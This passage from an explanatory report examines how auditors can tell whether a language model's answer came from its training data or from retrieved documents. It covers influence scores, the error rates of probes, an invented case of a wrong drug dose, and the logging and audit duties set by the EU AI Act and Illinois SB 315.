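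Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is feasible when the stand-in shares the target's *architecture family*, the general type of design, and infeasible when an outsider knows nothing about the design. The results for text are less encouraging. DistilGPT2 nearly matched a stand-in with exactly the target's design, but even that stand-in scored only 0.169. The researchers tried no unrelated designs on text, so the evidence that the family matters comes from images. There, ResNet-18 did worse than a much simpler network, which scored 0.137, even though ResNet-18 is in the same family as ResNet-9. Knowing that a commercial model is a transformer may therefore not be enough to build a good stand-in.

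Being able to query the target hardly helped. When the researchers also trained the stand-ins to imitate the target's outputs, the score went from 0.169 to 0.167 for the GPT-2 design and from 0.165 to 0.168 for DistilGPT2. A model can learn to give similar answers without its gradients becoming similar.

In another test, the target was GPT-2 fine-tuned on a set of Wikipedia text. Influence scores computed from GPT-2 before fine-tuning did slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model, at 0.182 against 0.161. Zhang and colleagues rightly present this as a way to save computing power. It is also a warning for auditors, because scores from the original model can't reflect anything learned from the fine-tuning text. They may mostly reflect which texts the model represents similarly.

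The researchers acknowledge that their measure evaluates a training recipe rather than one particular trained model, but an auditor wants to know about the particular model that was deployed. Using a stand-in model, the auditor could report at most that certain documents would tend to influence models of this kind. Even that requires the full training set, which the researchers assume the outsider has.

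### What would a probe's false alarms cost?

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers that should all be based on its documents, but 500 come from memory. A probe flags 95 per cent of the answers from memory (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 95 per cent of the others unflagged (its *specificity*).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| From documents | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
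| Total | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |

Only half of the probe's flags are right. Answers from documents are 19 times as common as answers from memory, so wrongly flagging 5 per cent of them produces as many flags as correctly flagging 95 per cent of the answers from memory. If only 100 answers came from memory, the probe would flag 95 of them and 495 answers from documents, so about 16 per cent of its flags would be right. With the original 500, its specificity, the share of document answers it correctly leaves unflagged, would have to reach about 99.4 per cent for 90 per cent of its flags to be right.

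Automatic blocking would be hard to justify on these numbers. It would withhold 475 answers that came from the documents, as they should have. Many of the other 475, which came from memory, would also have been correct. If four-fifths were, blocking would stop 95 wrong answers from memory and withhold 380 right ones. A mistaken flag would do little harm if the system instead showed the relevant passage beside each flagged answer.

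The probe would be more useful for choosing which answers people should review. Half of the answers it flags come from memory, compared with one in 20 in a random sample. A reviewer can find wrong answers by comparing them with the documents, but can't tell by reading the flagged answers which ones came from memory. To find out, the reviewer would have to rerun the model without the documents, and even that wouldn't show where the model got well-known facts.

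Counting is a better use for such a probe. If N is the number of answers and F is the number of flags, the auditor can estimate the number of answers from memory as

M = (F − 0.05N) / (0.95 − 0.05)

With 950 flags, M is 450/0.9 = 500, which is the correct total, although nobody knows which 500 answers they are. An operator could use this estimate to check whether a new version of the model relies on memory more than the old one. But the estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If the probe wrongly flags 7 per cent of the answers from documents and the auditor assumes 5 per cent, there will be 1,140 flags and the estimate will be 711 instead of 500.

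These figures also overstate the accuracy of a probe with an AUC of 95 per cent. Researchers often report AUC, which is not the same as sensitivity or specificity. If the scores for the two kinds of answer follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUC would reach only about 88 per cent on both. It would then flag about 1,600 answers, and 27 per cent of the flags would be right.

### Investigating a wrong dose

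Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant for the daily dose of a drug for a patient with poor kidney function. The assistant answers "10 mg" and cites the hospital's guideline. The guideline gives 10 mg for most adults, but 5 mg for patients with poor kidney function. A pharmacist notices the error before anyone gives the drug, and the hospital asks an auditor where the 10 mg came from. (The drug, the doses and all the results below are invented.)

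The auditor starts with the logs, which show that the model received the whole current guideline and that no other passage mentioned the drug. The auditor can write that the search worked and that the correct dose was in the context. The auditor can't conclude that the model ignored the guideline, because "10 mg" also appears in the guideline and the model may have taken the dose from the wrong line.

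The auditor then tests the model with the guideline removed. The model answers "10 mg" in 19 of 20 runs with the guideline and in 17 of 20 without it. The auditor can report that the model gives the wrong dose even without the guideline, so rewriting the guideline may not prevent the error. As in the capital of France example, this doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory, because the model may have read the wrong line of the guideline the first time.

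To test for a misreading, the auditor changes the guideline's dose for most adults from 10 mg to 12 mg and runs the model another 20 times. The model answers "12 mg" three times and "10 mg" 16 times. If it were simply copying the wrong line, it would have answered "12 mg" much more often. The auditor can report that simple copying is unlikely, but can't rule out that the line had some effect, since it may have reinforced the dose the model had memorized. If most of the answers had changed to "12 mg", the auditor could have reported that the model tends to take the dose from the wrong line.

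The model's developer then runs a probe on the original answer, and the probe labels it "memory". How much this adds depends on what the auditor already believed:

odds after = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

If memory and misreading seemed equally likely beforehand, a "memory" label from a probe with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity multiplies the odds of memory by 19, raising its probability to 95 per cent. But here the same number is in both the guideline and the model's memory, and the probe trained on AttriWiki did much worse when an answer was available from both. If sensitivity and specificity were 72 per cent in such cases, the odds would rise only 2.6-fold and the probability would be 72 per cent. The probe may also be responding to how familiar the dose is, and a familiar dose would also survive the removal test, so the two results are not fully independent.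 The auditor can report the label and the probe's accuracy on similar prompts with known sources. Without such a check, the label is weak evidence.

Finally, the developer searches the training text and finds 40 pages that give 10 mg for patients with poor kidney function, including an old leaflet from the manufacturer. The auditor can write that the model could have learned the wrong dose from these pages, but not that it learned it from the leaflet. If the pages had given 10 mg only for adults in general, the model might instead have inferred the dose by overlooking the exception. Finding no such pages wouldn't have ruled out training as the source, because a search can miss paraphrases, tables and text used only for fine-tuning.

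The auditor could report that the model probably recalled an outdated dose despite having the right one in its context, but could not rule out some influence from the guideline's other line. The hospital could strengthen this finding by testing more drugs. Errors should be most common for drugs whose recommended dose has changed if the problem is memory, or where a page lists several doses if the model is misreading. This test needs only questions with known answers, and it would probably help the hospital more than a more precise account of one error.

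### What does the law require?

Under the record-keeping rule in the European Union's AI Act, "high-risk" AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the system functioned (European Commission, *Article 12*).

This duty doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the hospital's assistant counted as a high-risk medical device and went on sale in 2027, a private hospital might use it for years without the duty applying.

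Article 12 is also vague about what the logs must contain. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record details such as the times of each use and the database searched. Other high-risk systems must record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. The article does not mention retrieved passages, though probably no one could trace a document-based assistant's answer without a record of them.

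Interpretations differ on what else to log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests keeping records that lead back to the training data, with an identifier for each dataset. These would help an auditor find the right dataset to search, but not the page from which the model learned a fact. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that these logs are insufficient because many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. Such logs would be enough for the removal test if the "inputs" included the full retrieved text.

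Zhang and colleagues note that Article 53 of the Act requires companies that build general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. A summary might show that a model was trained on medical websites, but an auditor can't search the summary for a wrong dose.

The European Union regulation leaves supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission alone and expands the powers of its AI Office over some of the systems built on them. The Office can order an operator to give access to its system, explain it and keep data. It can also inspect the operator's premises, appoint outside auditors and fine operators that don't comply. These powers mainly apply when the same company or group of companies makes both the model and the system. A smaller supplier that builds a medical assistant on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority. Access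 to a system might include its activations, but the regulation doesn't say so.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", but may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take them off the premises. The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the information reviewed, and state whether the developer has substantially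 complied with the law, including the requirement that developers follow their own published safety frameworks.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The hospital's wrong dose is far outside this definition. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. To apply that exclusion, an auditor has to find a public source that contains the information, which is corroborative attribution, but doesn't have to show that the model learned it from that source.

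None of these rules requires evidence from a model's internals. An auditor in Illinois could argue that such evidence is "reasonably necessary", and the AI Office could ask a company to explain its system's answers, but a company could comply with all the duties described here without running a probe. A legal requirement to use probes would be premature, because researchers have validated them poorly on cases where both sources contain the answer. A duty to log the exact context and model version would be easier to meet, and would let auditors run better tests later if the developer also kept the old version of the model.

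### From tested models to deployed ones

Researchers have tested most of these methods on small open models. The largest model in *The Attribution Blind Spot* has 32 billion weights, and researchers tested the probes that label individual answers on models with no more than 9 billion. Larger models store more facts, so they may more often already store a fact that also appears in the document they are reading, and the methods perform worst in that case.

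An auditor also can't carry a probe over from one model to another. In a small test on 50 passages, *The Attribution Blind Spot* found the strongest signal in layers 6 and 21 of a Qwen model with 48 layers, layer 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A company that updates its model every few months would have to find the signal, train the probe and measure its error rates each time. Running the method may be easier. The paper describes a prototype audit server that took 238 milliseconds on average, but the researchers haven't tested it in production.

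Deployed assistants also write much longer answers than the experiments examined. *The Attribution Blind Spot* used passages of 128 tokens and single exchanges, and the probes that label individual answers read only one name or one token. A medical assistant might write 300 words that include a dose from the guideline, a warning from memory and an inference about the patient's other drugs. A single label could not describe all three sources, so the auditor would need a label for each claim.

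*Agents*, systems in which a model takes many steps and uses tools, are harder to audit because they can write information from memory into their own context. Suppose an agent writes a dose from memory in its notes at step 3, then copies it from the notes into its report at step 10. A probe that labels the final answer "context" is right about step 10, but the dose originally came from memory. Memory can also influence which documents the agent finds, since the model writes its own search queries. If the dose in memory is 10 mg, the agent might search for "10 mg dose" and find an old page that confirms it.

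An auditor would therefore have to trace each claim back through the logs to the step where it first appeared, and test that step. Testing every step with a probe would produce too many false alarms. With a specificity of 95 per cent and independent errors, a 40-step task that never drew on memory would still have an 87 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. The removal test is also harder to use. If the auditor deletes a page the agent read at step 2, the agent may run different searches from step 3 onwards, and any of the new pages could then be the reason the final answer changed.
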